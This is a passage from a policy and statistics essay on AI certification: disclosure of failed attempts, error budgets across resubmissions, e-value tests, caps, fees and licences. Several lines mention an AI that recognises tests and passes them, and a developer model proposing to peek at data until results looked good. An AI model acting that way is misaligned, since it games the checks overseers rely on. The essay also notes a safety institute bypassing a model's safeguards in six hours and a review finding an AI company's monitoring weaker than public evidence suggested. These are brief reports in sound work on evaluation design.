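A regulator with a 70% standard considers one unsafe system left on sale about as bad as 2.3 safe systems withdrawn. It is therefore better off seeing the more cautious company's results but letting the less cautious one test in private. Herresthal predicts that trial registries improve regulators' decisions when the regulator and the company have similar standards, but can leave both worse off when their standards are far apart.

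The regulator can do better still by seeing the results only some of the time. In the example, the company with the 30% standard would still be willing to test if the regulator had a one-in-three chance of seeing the results. On average, about 107 unsafe systems would stay on sale and 40 safe ones would be withdrawn, which the regulator prefers to the outcomes in either of the first two rows. The further apart the standards are, the lower this chance has to be.

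Secrecy helps only if the company will act on bad test results. A company that cared nothing about safety would not run the tests, whether or not the results stayed secret. In the main version of the model, secrecy also helps the regulator only if a lack of clear results counts against the product. If it counted in the product's favour, the company would keep testing even under observation. It does count in the product's favour in many safety tests, because a long search that finds no failures is reassuring. However, Herresthal shows that secrecy can also help when evidence builds up gradually and may point either way, as it does when an assessor counts failures.

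All of this is theory, and it applies much less to a first approval than to a product already on sale. A company that cannot sell its system without a pass usually has nothing to lose by testing it. If evidence builds up gradually, the company may still want to stop as soon as it has enough for approval, but a test fixed at 400 trials removes that choice.

The objection is a good reason to keep a developer's own voluntary tests out of the attempt record, though developers should still have to report proven dangers, but it is a weak reason to hide formal applications to an assessor. Developers could avoid disclosure by relabelling an application as advice. As Farhi and colleagues note, credit rating agencies used to charge issuers one fee to indicate the likely rating and a second to issue it, so an issuer who disliked the indication could stop after the first. A rehearsal with an accredited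 assessor should therefore count as an attempt.

### Reasons that reveal too much

Disclosing why a system failed may show outsiders how to defeat a safeguard or reveal how the developer built the system. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, from an association of leading AI developers, proposes three levels of disclosure for tests of what models can do in biology. The public would learn the question, the general method, the main findings and the study's limitations. Trusted networks, which could include government agencies, researchers and other developers, would also receive detailed methods and descriptions of the threats. Specific vulnerabilities would be shared only with those who need to act on them, such as the developer and national security agencies. A wider audience could learn of these vulnerabilities once they are fixed or after a set period, such as 12 months.

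These levels depend partly on the result. For instance, the forum advises against naming the tested model if the test found a vulnerability that could greatly increase the risk of biological harm, unless the model is already public. That is sensible for a single research report. In an attempt record, though, it would remove the most serious failures, and readers could mistake the gap for a clean history. It would be better to publish the existence of every attempt under a fixed rule and to delay only the dangerous details. The levels might then look like this:

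| Information | Regulator | Next assessor | Customers and the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number, dates and verdicts of attempts | Immediately | When the developer applies | With the next pass, or after 12 months without one |
| Configurations | Full details | Full details | A digest and a summary of the changes |
| Reasons for failures | Full details | Full details, but not for the graders | A broad category at first, and details after a repair or 12 months |

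The delay in the first row protects plans for unreleased products, since rivals could learn from a failed attempt what a developer was working on. But when a system already on sale fails a renewal, its customers need to know at once, even if the explanation has to wait. If attackers could tell from the category alone where to look, the assessor could hold it back until the repair. Nobody has established that 12 months is the right period.

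Outsiders still need some way of knowing whether the missing details matter, and an intermediary can help. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, was based on the internal version of Anthropic's August 2026 report. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, mainly because its models' capabilities were limited. But examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review let METR tell outsiders this without publishing the examples.

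The terms of that review were weak because Anthropic could have vetoed it or removed any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions during the company's checks. If Anthropic had vetoed the review, the public might never have known it existed.

The next month METR had better terms for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic could remove non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose any removals and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. In the earlier pilot with four companies, METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant, and some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. A certification scheme could go further and require the assessor to state after each redaction whether the missing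 material would make a reader more or less confident in the system.

### What companies said about rejected drugs

Drug regulation offers evidence of what happens when companies report their own rejections. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sends a "complete response letter" when it will not approve an application in its current form. For many years it generally kept these letters confidential, so investors and doctors had to rely on the companies' announcements.

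In a 2015 *BMJ* study, Peter Lurie and colleagues at the FDA compared 61 letters from 2008 to 2013 with the companies' press releases. The press releases matched 93 of the 687 statements in the letters, or 14%. The share was almost the same for statements about safety, at 15%, though some of the missing statements may have been minor. In 11 cases the company issued no press release, and in another 13 the press release matched nothing in the letter. The FDA asked for a new clinical trial of safety or effectiveness in 32 letters, and 19 of the companies mentioned this. In seven letters it reported higher death rates among patients who took the drug, which only one of the companies mentioned.

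Developers of AI systems would have similar reasons to be selective about what they disclose. The study therefore supports having the regulator or assessor publish failures, rather than only requiring developers to describe them.

The FDA has since begun to publish the letters itself. In July 2025 it released more than 200, mostly about products that it had later approved. That first batch resembled a record of failed attempts that covers only AI systems that eventually passed. It helped people judge approved drugs but revealed little about the kinds of drug that never win approval. In September 2025 the FDA added 89 letters, including some about applications that were still pending or that companies had withdrawn, and promised to publish new letters promptly after sending them. It removes trade secrets and confidential commercial information before publishing.

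The two theoretical objections are weaker for FDA drug approval, because a company the FDA refuses cannot turn to a more lenient American regulator, and it cannot sell a new drug without running trials. They would also be weaker for an AI scheme with one common threshold and a compulsory first assessment. Designers of a voluntary scheme with competing standards should take them more seriously.

### What a certificate should show

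Readers also need to know whether a result includes the system's safeguards. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, argue that developers should report a model's dangerous capabilities without safeguards as well as its behaviour with them. Suppose one model completes 60% of dangerous tasks without safeguards, and its safeguards stop 99% of those successes, leaving 0.6%. A second model has no safeguards and also completes 0.6%. If someone bypasses the safeguards, as the UK AI Security Institute did with GPT-5.5 in six hours, the first model's rate could rise to 60%, while the second model's would stay the same.

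Bowen and colleagues illustrated the difference with four older models. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used harmless chemistry questions to estimate each model's chemistry knowledge, then rewrote the questions as realistic dangerous requests. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o answered 70–75% of the harmless questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests, while o1 complied with fewer than 15%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, but they answered only 55% and 45% of the harmless questions correctly. Reporting compliance alone would have made these two look much like o1, although o1 would be more dangerous if its safeguards failed.

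A published failure can mislead readers if the record doesn't say which configuration was tested. Anthropic describes it as standard practice to run hacking tests without the released model's safeguards, so a bad result may concern a configuration that no customer can use. Without that detail, a journalist could report that a product failed its safety test when the test only measured what the model could do without safeguards.

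According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic also advised developers in November 2026 to document their test configurations and report statistical uncertainty. The company recommended measuring how often a model refuses harmless requests as well as how often it complies with harmful ones.

An entry for the agent that approves product reviews might look like this, with invented figures:

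| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Verdict | Pass, June 14, 2027; expires December 14, 2027 |
| Configuration | Version 3, with its digest; a change to the model, permissions or email filter voids the pass |
| Declared use | English product reviews, 60% plainly written and 40% full of slang |
| Test | 400 fresh cases; threshold 5%; at most 11 failures; at most a 2.5% chance of a false pass |
| Result with safeguards | 9 failures (2.25%); upper estimate 4.2% |
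| Result without the email filter | 38 failures in 400 separate cases (9.5%) |
| Harmless reviews wrongly rejected | 3% |
| Attempt 1, March 2 | Version 1, Assessor A: failed, with 24 failures in 400 cases, mostly published contact details |
| Attempt 2, April 20 | Version 2, with a new email filter, Assessor A: developer withdrew after 150 cases and 8 failures |
| Attempt 3, June 14 | Version 3, with a new model, Assessor B: passed |
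| Choice of assessor | The developer chose and paid both |
| Withheld material | Details of one fault from attempt 1, until September 2027; Assessor B has seen them and confirmed the repair |

A shop considering this agent would learn far more from the entry than from a "pass" alone. The developer changed the system before each new attempt, so the shop can learn little from the earlier results about whether an unchanged system could pass by luck. But the developer also changed assessors after withdrawing from a test in which 5.3% of cases had gone wrong, and the shop could reasonably ask Assessor A why. A shop that planned to replace the email filter with its own could not rely on the pass, because without the filter the agent fails nearly twice as often as the threshold allows.

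## Error budgets across resubmissions

An assessor who allows resubmission can decide in advance how much risk of a false pass to accept across all attempts. This total is an error budget, and each attempt uses a share of it. An attempt with a smaller share faces a stricter test. In a 400-trial test with a 5% failure-rate threshold, a system can fail at most 12 trials if the attempt's share is a 5% risk of a false pass, ten if it is 1% and seven if it is 0.1%.

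The budget can limit either the chance that a developer ever gets a false pass or the share of its passes that are false. Limiting one does not limit the other, so the assessor has to choose which one to limit.

### Three schedules for the same five attempts

deVadoss compares three ways of sharing out an allowance. The simplest gives every attempt the full 5%. Under halving, the first attempt gets 2.5% and each later one gets half as much as the one before. The third, alpha-investing, comes from Foster and Stine (2008), in *Alpha-Investing*, who designed it for statisticians testing many hypotheses one after another. It treats the allowance like money in an account.

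In a simple version of alpha-investing, the account starts at 5% and the assessor stakes half the balance on each attempt. If the system fails, the account loses the stake. If it passes, the account keeps the stake and earns another 5%. (A stake of s allows a false-pass chance of s/(1 + s), which is slightly less than s.)

Suppose a developer submits five versions of the agent that approves product reviews, each to a fresh 400-trial test, and they fail 15, 14, 8, 13 and 9 trials. Each cell gives the permitted false-pass chance, the most failures that can pass, and the verdict:

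| Attempt | Failures | Full allowance | Halving | Alpha-investing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 5%, 12, fail | 2.5%, 11, fail | 2.4%, 11, fail |
| 2 | 14 | 5%, 12, fail | 1.25%, 10, fail | 1.2%, 10, fail |
| 3 | 8 | 5%, 12, pass | 0.63%, 9, pass | 0.62%, 9, pass |
| 4 | 13 | 5%, 12, fail | 0.31%, 8, fail | 3.0%, 11, fail |
| 5 | 9 | 5%, 12, pass | 0.16%, 7, fail | 1.5%, 10, pass |

The three schedules give the same verdicts on the first four versions. The fifth version fails under halving but passes under the other two, because halving kept tightening the test after the third version passed. Under alpha-investing, the third version's pass raised the balance from 1.25% to 6.25%.

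Using the full error allowance on each attempt provides no guarantee across attempts. A system exactly at the threshold has a 3.6% chance of passing each time, so if a developer submits 20 such systems, there is a 51% chance that at least one passes.

Halving the share of the error budget at each attempt limits the chance of ever giving a false pass to 5%. The shares are 2.5%, 1.25%, 0.625% and so on, and they never add up to more than 5%. The chance of at least one false pass cannot exceed the sum of the chances at each attempt, so the limit holds for any number of attempts, even if the versions resemble each other.

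Alpha-investing limits something close to the share of passes that are false. In the version above, it guarantees that

(average number of false passes) / (average number of passes + 1) ≤ 5%

deVadoss adds 0.95 instead of 1, which makes little difference. The extra 1 matters most when passes are rare. A developer who gets one pass on average could have a 10% chance that it is false without breaking the limit.

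Alpha-investing with half stakes is almost identical to halving until the first pass, as the first three rows show. The choice between them therefore hardly matters for a developer who resubmits one failing product only until it passes, but it does matter for a product that has to pass repeatedly, for example because its certificate expires or an update voids it.

### Why halving eventually makes a pass impossible

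A system that fails 5% of the time has a chance of 0.95^400, or about 1.2 in a billion, of getting through 400 trials without a failure. If the permitted chance is lower than that, even a perfect result is not good enough. Halving the permitted chance at each attempt reaches this point at the 26th attempt.

The test becomes nearly useless much earlier. From the 21st attempt, a system must complete every trial without failing, and one with a true failure rate of 2% has only a 0.03% chance of doing so. A larger test would help, but the assessor would need about 1,000 trials to give that system the same 89% chance of passing on its tenth attempt as on its first.

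The allowance can also shrink more slowly. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, designed an error budget for AI systems that revise themselves, in which a change takes effect only if a test shows that it is an improvement. One of their schedules gives attempt k a share of 1/(k(k + 1)) of the total: a half, a sixth, a twelfth and so on. These shares also add up to no more than the whole, so the limit on ever giving a false pass is the same as under halving. With a 5% total and 400 trials, the two schedules would treat a 2% system as follows:

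| Attempt | Chance of a pass under halving | Chance of a pass under the slower schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 89% |
| 2 | 82% | 72% |
| 5 | 45% | 45% |
| 10 | 10% | 31% |
| 24 | 0.03% | 19% |

The slower schedule is stricter than halving on the second attempt but much more lenient after the fifth. It keeps a pass possible for more than 6,000 attempts, so there is little reason to use halving for a product that will need many renewals.

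Any schedule that splits the error budget across attempts makes real improvements harder to detect. Wu and colleagues calculate that, with at most 512 observations, their test detects a certain small improvement 28.7% of the time if it can use the full 5% error budget, but only 4.6% of the time on the tenth attempt. With the tenth attempt's share of the budget, even the best possible test would detect it only 14.6% of the time.

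In their simulations of four artificial settings, testing each change separately at 5% led to at least one mistaken change in 3.4–4.0% of runs. The budget cut that share to 0.15–0.20%, but nearly all the mistakes it prevented were changes that made no difference, rather than harmful ones. In one setting, it also reduced the number of useful changes per run from 5.36 to 5.03 and raised the number of comparisons needed from 5,960 to 7,135. An assessor whose individual tests rarely pass a seriously unsafe system may therefore gain little from a budget.

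### A simulation of 24 re-entries

deVadoss's simulation of deployments that have to qualify 24 times also compared the three schedules. As before, each system has a 70% chance of being acceptable, with a 2% failure rate. The unacceptable systems fail exactly 5% of the time in one scenario and 8% of the time in the other. With an overall allowance of 5%, these are the results over 5,000 repetitions:

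| Failure rate of unacceptable systems | Schedule | Sequences with at least one false pass | Acceptable systems that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Full allowance | 23.1% | 94% |
| 5% | Halving | 1.0% | 21% |
| 5% | Alpha-investing | 33.8% | 92% |
| 8% | Full allowance | 0.02% | 94% |
| 8% | Halving | 0% | 21% |
| 8% | Alpha-investing | 0.08% | 92% |

When the unacceptable systems fail 8% of the time, false passes are very rare. Such a system averages 32 failures, but it can pass only with 12 or fewer, even with the full allowance. That happens in about three of every 100,000 attempts, and a typical sequence contains only seven attempts by unacceptable systems. Halving the allowance therefore prevents almost no false passes, but it still rejects four out of five acceptable systems. deVadoss added the 5% scenario after the first run because the planned 8% scenario could not show false passes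 building up, and disclosed the change.

Alpha-investing produced more false passes than the full allowance did, even in the scenario at the threshold. Most of the systems are good, so passes are frequent and the balance grows. With the half-stake rule above, two passes in a row raise the balance to 15%, and the third attempt gets an allowance of 7.0%. By deVadoss's measure, 2.7% of passes were false under alpha-investing and 1.6% under the full allowance. Both are within the 5% limit, but the full allowance, which is the simplest schedule, did slightly better on every measure in this simulation.

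The advantage of alpha-investing is that its limit still holds if the mix of applicants gets worse. Suppose all 24 systems are exactly at the threshold, so that any pass is false. With the full allowance, the developer has a 58% chance of at least one false pass. Under alpha-investing, that chance is at most about 5%, because the balance shrinks with every failure. An assessor who knows that most applicants are good may not need this protection, but few assessors will know that in advance.

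The simulation also assumes that each new system's quality does not depend on earlier verdicts. Real developers could track their error-budget balance and use it to decide what to submit.

### Easy passes that pay for risky ones

Under alpha-investing, a developer could build up its allowance by submitting ten simple chatbots that are certain to pass, and then submit the agent it is worried about. After ten passes in a row, the balance in the example would be 55%. The next attempt would get an allowance of 21.6%, which permits 16 failures, and a system at the threshold would have a 21% chance of passing.

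*Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory* (2017) calls this problem "piggybacking". The opposite problem is "alpha-death", in which a run of failures leaves too little allowance for any later test to succeed. The paper proposes giving old results less weight as time passes. In certification, a simpler precaution would be to cap the allowance for a single attempt at 5%, whatever the balance.

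The measure is a ratio of two averages, and *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (2016) points out that it can differ greatly from the average share of passes that are false. In an extreme case, nine series of attempts out of ten end with a single pass, which is false, and the tenth ends with 200 correct passes. The average series then has 20.9 passes, of which 0.9 are false. With 1 added to the denominator, the measure is 0.9/21.9, or 4.1%, even though every pass is false in nine of the ten series. Foster and Stine acknowledge that theirs is the weaker criterion.

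### Tests that stay valid under continuous checking

A fixed test of 400 trials is wasteful if a system is plainly good after 200, and frustrating if the system misses the pass mark by one failure. But the assessor cannot simply stop as soon as the results look favourable. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) explains why in terms of the p-value, the chance of a result at least this extreme if there is no real effect. Someone who keeps collecting data and checking the p-value is certain to see it fall below 0.05 eventually, even when there is no effect.

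E-values avoid this. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of recent statistical methods, describes an e-value as the winnings of someone who bets against a hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. Here the hypothesis is that the system fails at least 5% of the time, and the assessor bets that it fails only 2% of the time. The assessor starts with one unit and stakes everything on each trial. A success multiplies the winnings by 0.98/0.95, or about 1.03, and a failure multiplies them by 0.02/0.05, or 0.4. For a system exactly at the threshold, the average multiplier is

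0.95 × (0.98/0.95) + 0.05 × 0.4 = 1

so the assessor can expect no profit. For a worse system, the average is below 1. Ville's inequality, a theorem about games of this kind, then guarantees that the winnings have at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever reaching 40. The assessor can check after every trial and give a pass as soon as they do, with at most a 2.5% chance of a false pass.

A system with no failures passes after 119 trials, and each failure adds about 30. A system with a true failure rate of 2% needs about 305 trials on average, compared with 400 in the fixed test. Because the test can stop at any point, it is stricter than a fixed test of the same length. After 400 trials, a system can pass with at most nine failures, unless the winnings reached 40 earlier.

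This gives the assessor a fair way to treat an unchanged system that narrowly failed. A system with 12 failures in 400 trials misses the fixed standard by one failure. Its e-value is 2.9, and if the assessor has used the e-value from the start, the test can continue. The system would pass after 85 more trials without a failure, or after about 216 more on average if its true failure rate is 2%. The earlier failures still count, so the developer gets a longer test rather than a fresh attempt.

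A changed configuration has to start again at one unit, because winnings from the old system are not evidence about the new one. deVadoss therefore uses e-values within each attempt and divides an error budget across attempts. The winnings must reach 80 if the second attempt's share of the budget is 1.25%, and 160 if the third's is 0.625%. With an open-ended test, halving the share at each attempt no longer makes a pass impossible, and each further attempt adds only about 57 trials on average for a 2% system.

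E-values also let the assessor choose which cases to test next. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, use them in audits that search for groups of cases where a system does badly. They tried the method on a language model that extracts facts about patients' social circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. The model agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in its worst category. An automated auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories, and some audits in their experiments reached a conclusion after about 20 cases.

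Those quick conclusions were that a system had a fault. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can do better than chance at clearing a system before the auditor has used up a search quota fixed in advance. In their simulations, auditors who followed a rigid plan often passed systems that had a serious weakness. This did not violate the statistical guarantee, which covers only the auditor's own search. Using an e-value can therefore shorten a test but does not compensate for an auditor who looks in the wrong places.

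### A lifetime budget for systems that keep changing

Medical software was an early case of this problem. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied rules for approving updates automatically. One simple rule compares each update with the version currently in use and allows a small loss on some measures. If each update may add half a percentage point to the failure rate, six updates can raise it from 2% to 5%. Feng and colleagues call this decline "bio-creep". In their simulations, it happened regularly under rules that did not limit errors across updates. Rules that used ideas from alpha-investing kept it under control and still approved most of the useful updates. Requiring every update to meet a fixed 5% threshold also prevents this drift, but passes due to luck still accumulate if each update gets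 the full error allowance again.

Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, apply a lifetime error budget to AI data-analysis agents that developers keep updating. One agent decides whether a drug delivers its active substance to the body in the same way as a reference product. It may wrongly declare two products equivalent at most 5% of the time.

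Before an update is used, the assessor freezes it and runs it on newly simulated studies of products that are not equivalent. The update passes only if a cautious upper estimate of its error rate is at most 4.52% in every simulated situation. The lifetime budget allows at most a 0.5% chance of ever passing a version whose true error rate exceeds this limit. The limit and the budget together keep the chance of wrongly declaring products equivalent in any one study within 5%, since 4.52% + 0.5% × (1 − 4.52%) ≈ 5%.

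The assessor sets aside 0.1% for checking a standard statistical analysis that serves as a reference, and shares the remaining 0.4% among the updates. Update r receives

0.4% × 6 / (π² × r²)

which is 0.24% for the first update, 0.06% for the second and 0.002% for the tenth. Every attempt uses up its share, whether or not it passes. If only successful updates counted, a developer could resubmit after each failure at no cost. Without any budget, if each update got a separate check at 95% confidence, the chance of having let through a bad version could exceed one half after 14 updates.

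The tests have to grow as the shares shrink, but only slowly, because the number of simulated studies depends on the logarithm of the share. For example, the second agent in the study decides whether to launch new features in a shopping app. If an update never launches a feature that the agent's reference analysis would not launch, it needs 1,414 simulated studies per situation as the first update and 4,050 as the thousandth. If each share were half the previous one, the thousandth update would need about 134,000.

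In the experiments, the language model Claude Sonnet 5.5 played the developer and proposed one change in each of ten rounds. Sun and colleagues ran each method 20 times. With no checks, the error rate reached 9.8% for the drug agent and 18.3% for the shopping agent. With the budget, neither rate exceeded 4.5%. The final drug agent had 82% of the ability to detect real effects that the developer could have achieved if the assessor had known every version's true error rate, and the final shopping agent had 96%.

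In one run, the developer model proposed checking the shopping data every day and launching as soon as the result looked good, which raised the error rate to 17%. After the assessor rejected this, the model devised a rule that allowed early launches only on very strong evidence.

These results support the budget, with some reservations. A fixed set of simulated studies, reused for every update, did just as well for the shopping agent, but it let through drug agents with error rates above 5% in a fifth of the runs. Each run lasted only ten rounds, so the figure for the thousandth update comes from theory. The guarantee covers only the kinds of study that the assessor simulates. The drug agents' error rates exceeded 5% in at most 24 of 690 other situations, and the highest was 5.8%. The method also assumes that an agent cannot tell a simulated study from a real one.

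The two agents make their final decisions with ordinary code, so the assessor could run thousands of simulated studies without calling a language model. Cost would be a bigger obstacle for a review agent, which would need a real run and a graded result for every case.

A budget also limits only the errors the assessor chooses to count. *Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (Lanotte, 2026) describes a lifetime budget for a monitoring system in which an AI model proposes changes to the rules, such as how soon staff must respond to a hospital alarm. A proposed rule can do well on alarms as a whole while failing on the most urgent ones, so Lanotte requires it to pass on both. The limit on errors holds whoever or whatever proposes the change, but the tests used only artificial data.

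### One budget per company

If every product has its own error budget, a developer can get extra budgets by presenting one product as several. Suppose it splits the review agent into ten, for books, shoes, toys and so on, each with its own 5% budget under halving. If all ten fail exactly 5% of the time and the developer resubmits each one until it passes or runs out of chances, there is about a 30% chance that at least one gets a false pass, compared with less than 4% for a single agent.

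deVadoss proposes one budget for the whole company. The regulator fixes the total, and the company divides it among its products however it likes. It might give 3% to the review agent, 1.5% to an agent that issues refunds and 0.5% to everything else. As long as the shares add up to no more than 5%, the chance of any false pass stays within 5%. Splitting a product then gains the company nothing, because the parts have to divide the same share.

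The drawback is that a large company faces much stricter tests than a small one. With one attempt per product, equal shares and 400 trials each, a system with a 2% failure rate would fare like this:

| Products in the company | Share for each | Failures permitted | Chance that a 2% system passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 12 | 94% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 9 | 72% |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 4 | 10% |

A bank whose employees build thousands of agents could hardly operate under such a rule without much larger tests. It could apply the budget only to products that might do serious harm and limit the share of false passes among the rest. The bank would then need to keep separate accounts for the two groups. Otherwise, harmless products could increase the error allowance for dangerous ones.

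The rule also limits each company's chance of a false pass, not the total across the market. If 1,000 companies each have a 5% budget, up to 50 could have a false pass on average. A company could also regain the advantage of splitting its product by splitting itself into subsidiaries, so the budget has to cover them too.

Changing assessors could reset the count in the same way, unless all assessors share one error budget. Wu and colleagues add two practical rules that a shared budget would need. The assessor reserves each attempt's share of the budget before seeing any results, and a failed or interrupted attempt still uses up its share. A developer then can't gain extra budget by cancelling a test or restarting the whole process.

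## Caps, fees, waiting periods and other rules of resubmission

An error budget sets how strict the test is on each attempt. Other rules set how often a developer may apply, how soon it may reapply and what it pays. The argument against unlimited resubmission assumes that attempts are cheap, that unsafe systems have some chance of passing, that failures stay hidden, and that the developer's changes don't make the system safer. Most of these rules make at least one of those assumptions less likely to hold.

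### Caps and waiting periods

A cap on attempts leaves all four premises in place but limits how much resubmission raises an unsafe system's chance of passing. With three attempts at deVadoss's 400-trial test, a system that fails 5% of the time has a 5.6% chance of passing at least once, compared with 32% over 20 attempts. Developers also have more reason to test a system themselves before using one of their three attempts.

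The cap is hardest on acceptable systems near the threshold. A system with a 3.3% failure rate passes a third of its attempts, so it has a 30% chance of failing all three. A lifetime cap would then bar the product permanently, even if the developer later improved it. The doctors in McManus and Ludka's study were still improving at their tenth attempt. A yearly cap is less severe. Neither cap works if the developer can rename the product, apply through a subsidiary or go to another assessor.

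A waiting period slows repeated attempts and gives the developer time to repair the system properly. If a developer has to wait 90 days after every failed attempt, a system that fails 2% of the time loses an average of 11 days before it passes, and one that fails 3.3% of the time loses six months. A system that fails 5% of the time would need about 13 years if it were left unchanged. But the wait also delays developers who can fix a fault in a day. Unless the scheme bans parallel applications, developers can easily evade the wait by entering several versions at once.

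*Incentive design in sequential statistical protocols* (Nguyen, Fallah and Jordan, 2026) analyses timeouts as an incentive. In the model, a tester who sees only test results can still encourage effort and careful selection by making future access to testing depend on past results. If a failure locks the whole company out for three months, and the delay to its other products would cost $3 million, the company will hesitate to submit a product it doubts will pass. The same rule could severely disrupt a bank with thousands of agents, so a company-wide timeout makes sense only for dangerous products.

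### Explaining and registering changes

An assessor can require the developer to explain what it changed and why the change should help. This is meant to discourage resubmissions whose changes don't make the system safer. After a false fail, however, there may have been nothing wrong with the system, and the developer would have to invent a fault to repair. The developer should therefore be allowed to answer that it changed nothing, with the earlier failures still counting.

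An AI model can write a plausible explanation in seconds, so the explanation needs to include a prediction. The developer of the agent that approves product reviews might say that a new filter will cut leaks of spelled-out email addresses from 14 in 400 cases to no more than two. The assessor can check this prediction on practice cases before using a fresh test on the new version.

Registering each configuration in the attempt record before its test makes failures harder to hide. An honest developer loses little by it, except that a false fail stays on file. Registration doesn't stop a developer from rehearsing privately on similar cases, or from registering 30 variants in the hope that nobody reads the list.

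### Stricter tests after a failure

Making the test stricter after each failure, for example by halving the error budget, reduces an unsafe system's chance of passing. This requires a reliable count of failures, which a developer can reset by presenting a retry as a new product. McCloskey and Michaillat calculate a stricter standard that applies from the first attempt, so it requires no count. But it also makes the first attempt harder for developers who never intended to retry.

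### A fee that makes unsafe applications unprofitable

A fee can do more than cover the assessor's costs. In *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, Bates, Jordan, Sklar and Soloff study how to make applying unprofitable for a company that knows its product is bad. For a pass-or-fail test the condition is

V × α ≤ C

where V is what a pass is worth to the developer, α is the highest chance that an unsafe system passes, and C is the fee. The regulator doesn't need to know which systems are unsafe, because their developers have a reason to stay away.

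Suppose a pass is worth $10 million and each attempt at the 400-trial test costs $250,000:

| True failure rate | Chance of a pass | Expected income | Expected profit after the fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 89.0% | $8.9 million | $8.65 million |
| 3.3% | 33% | $3.3 million | $3.05 million |
| 4.6% | 4.2% | $420,000 | $170,000 |
| 5% | 1.9% | $190,000 | −$60,000 |
| 6% | 0.20% | $20,000 | −$230,000 |

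The developer of an unsafe system expects to lose money on every attempt, so retrying doesn't help it. A 5% system would need about 53 attempts on average, which at $250,000 each would cost $13 million for a pass worth $10 million. The fee deters retrying only if it applies to each attempt, because a single payment of $250,000 for unlimited attempts would be far less than the pass is worth.

The fee also makes developers who are unsure of their systems give up after a few failed attempts. A developer who initially thinks its system is equally likely to have a failure rate of 2% or 5% should stop after three. If all developers behave this way and hide their failed attempts, a system that passes is still 95% likely to have the 2% failure rate. The fee thus works like a cap of three attempts, but doesn't require anyone to count them.

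The main difficulty is that a pass is worth different amounts to different companies. If a pass is worth $1 billion, each attempt with a system that has a 5% failure rate earns an expected $19 million, so a $250,000 fee would not deter the company. The regulator would have to charge about a hundred times as much or make the test much stricter. If the fee stayed the same, the test could allow only six failures, and a system with a 2% failure rate would pass 31% of the time. A small company whose pass is worth $200,000 would lose money by paying the fee, even if its system were perfect.

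Refunding the fee for a successful attempt would help honest developers and barely weaken the deterrent. A 5% system's expected income would rise from $190,000 to $195,000, still less than the fee. The refund must not cover earlier failures, or a rich developer could keep trying until it passed and got all its fees back. A public body should hold the fees, since an assessor that kept them only after failures would profit from failing developers.

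Subsidies are another way to help. In *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments*, the regulator pays a share of a company's testing costs and decides after each trial whether to approve the product or require more evidence. But a subsidy covering 80% of the $250,000 would make it profitable to submit a 5% system. Subsidising the testing and keeping a separate, forfeitable deposit would be safer.

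No affordable fee deters a developer whose system recognises tests. The 6% system in deVadoss's example is one such system, and it passes about three attempts in four.

### One fee for a test that continues

Charging a new fee makes sense for a changed system, but it is harder to justify when an unchanged system has narrowly failed and only needs more trials. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, by Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, covers this second case. The company pays once, evidence about a fixed product accumulates, and the company may stop whenever it likes. The paper proves that if the reward comes at the end, unsafe applicants cannot profit under any stopping strategy if and only if the reward divided by the fee behaves like an e-value, the betting winnings used in open-ended tests.

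The reward can also come in stages. If the developer receives r₁ when its e-value first reaches a₁, a further r₂ when it reaches a₂ and so on, unsafe developers cannot expect a profit as long as

r₁/a₁ + r₂/a₂ + … ≤ C

Suppose the developer of the review agent pays a fee of $250,000. If the agent reaches an e-value of 10, the developer may run a limited trial worth $1 million. If it reaches 40, the agent gets wider access worth another $6 million. An unsafe agent has at most a 1 in 10 chance of reaching the limited trial and a 1 in 40 chance of reaching wider access, so its developer can expect to receive at most $100,000 + $150,000 = $250,000, which equals the fee.

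A good agent can therefore start earning before it has a full pass. The guarantee does not cover a revised agent, which would have to pay and start again. Chugg and colleagues tested their strategies only in simulations, where companies that had to estimate their own product's strength as they went along sometimes earned much less than better-informed ones, particularly if the evidence was weak or they were impatient. Small developers may be in that position.

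### Licences that grow with the evidence

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to AI providers and asks when it can lead every provider that meets the rules, and no others, to apply. A provider pays an entry fee and chooses from a menu of licences. Each licence turns test results into a limit on what the provider may charge, with an overall cap.

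A cap on total earnings would largely solve the problem of unequal stakes, because a pass could not be worth more than the cap to anyone. With a fee of $250,000 and a cap of $10 million, the review agent's licence could be worth the fee multiplied by its e-value, up to the cap. After 400 trials, the licence would be worth the full $10 million with nine failures, $4.8 million with ten, about $730,000 with 12 and $372 with 20. An acceptable agent that narrowly failed would get a small licence instead of nothing. The regulator would still need to stop the developer from bundling the agent free with another product and making the money on that product.

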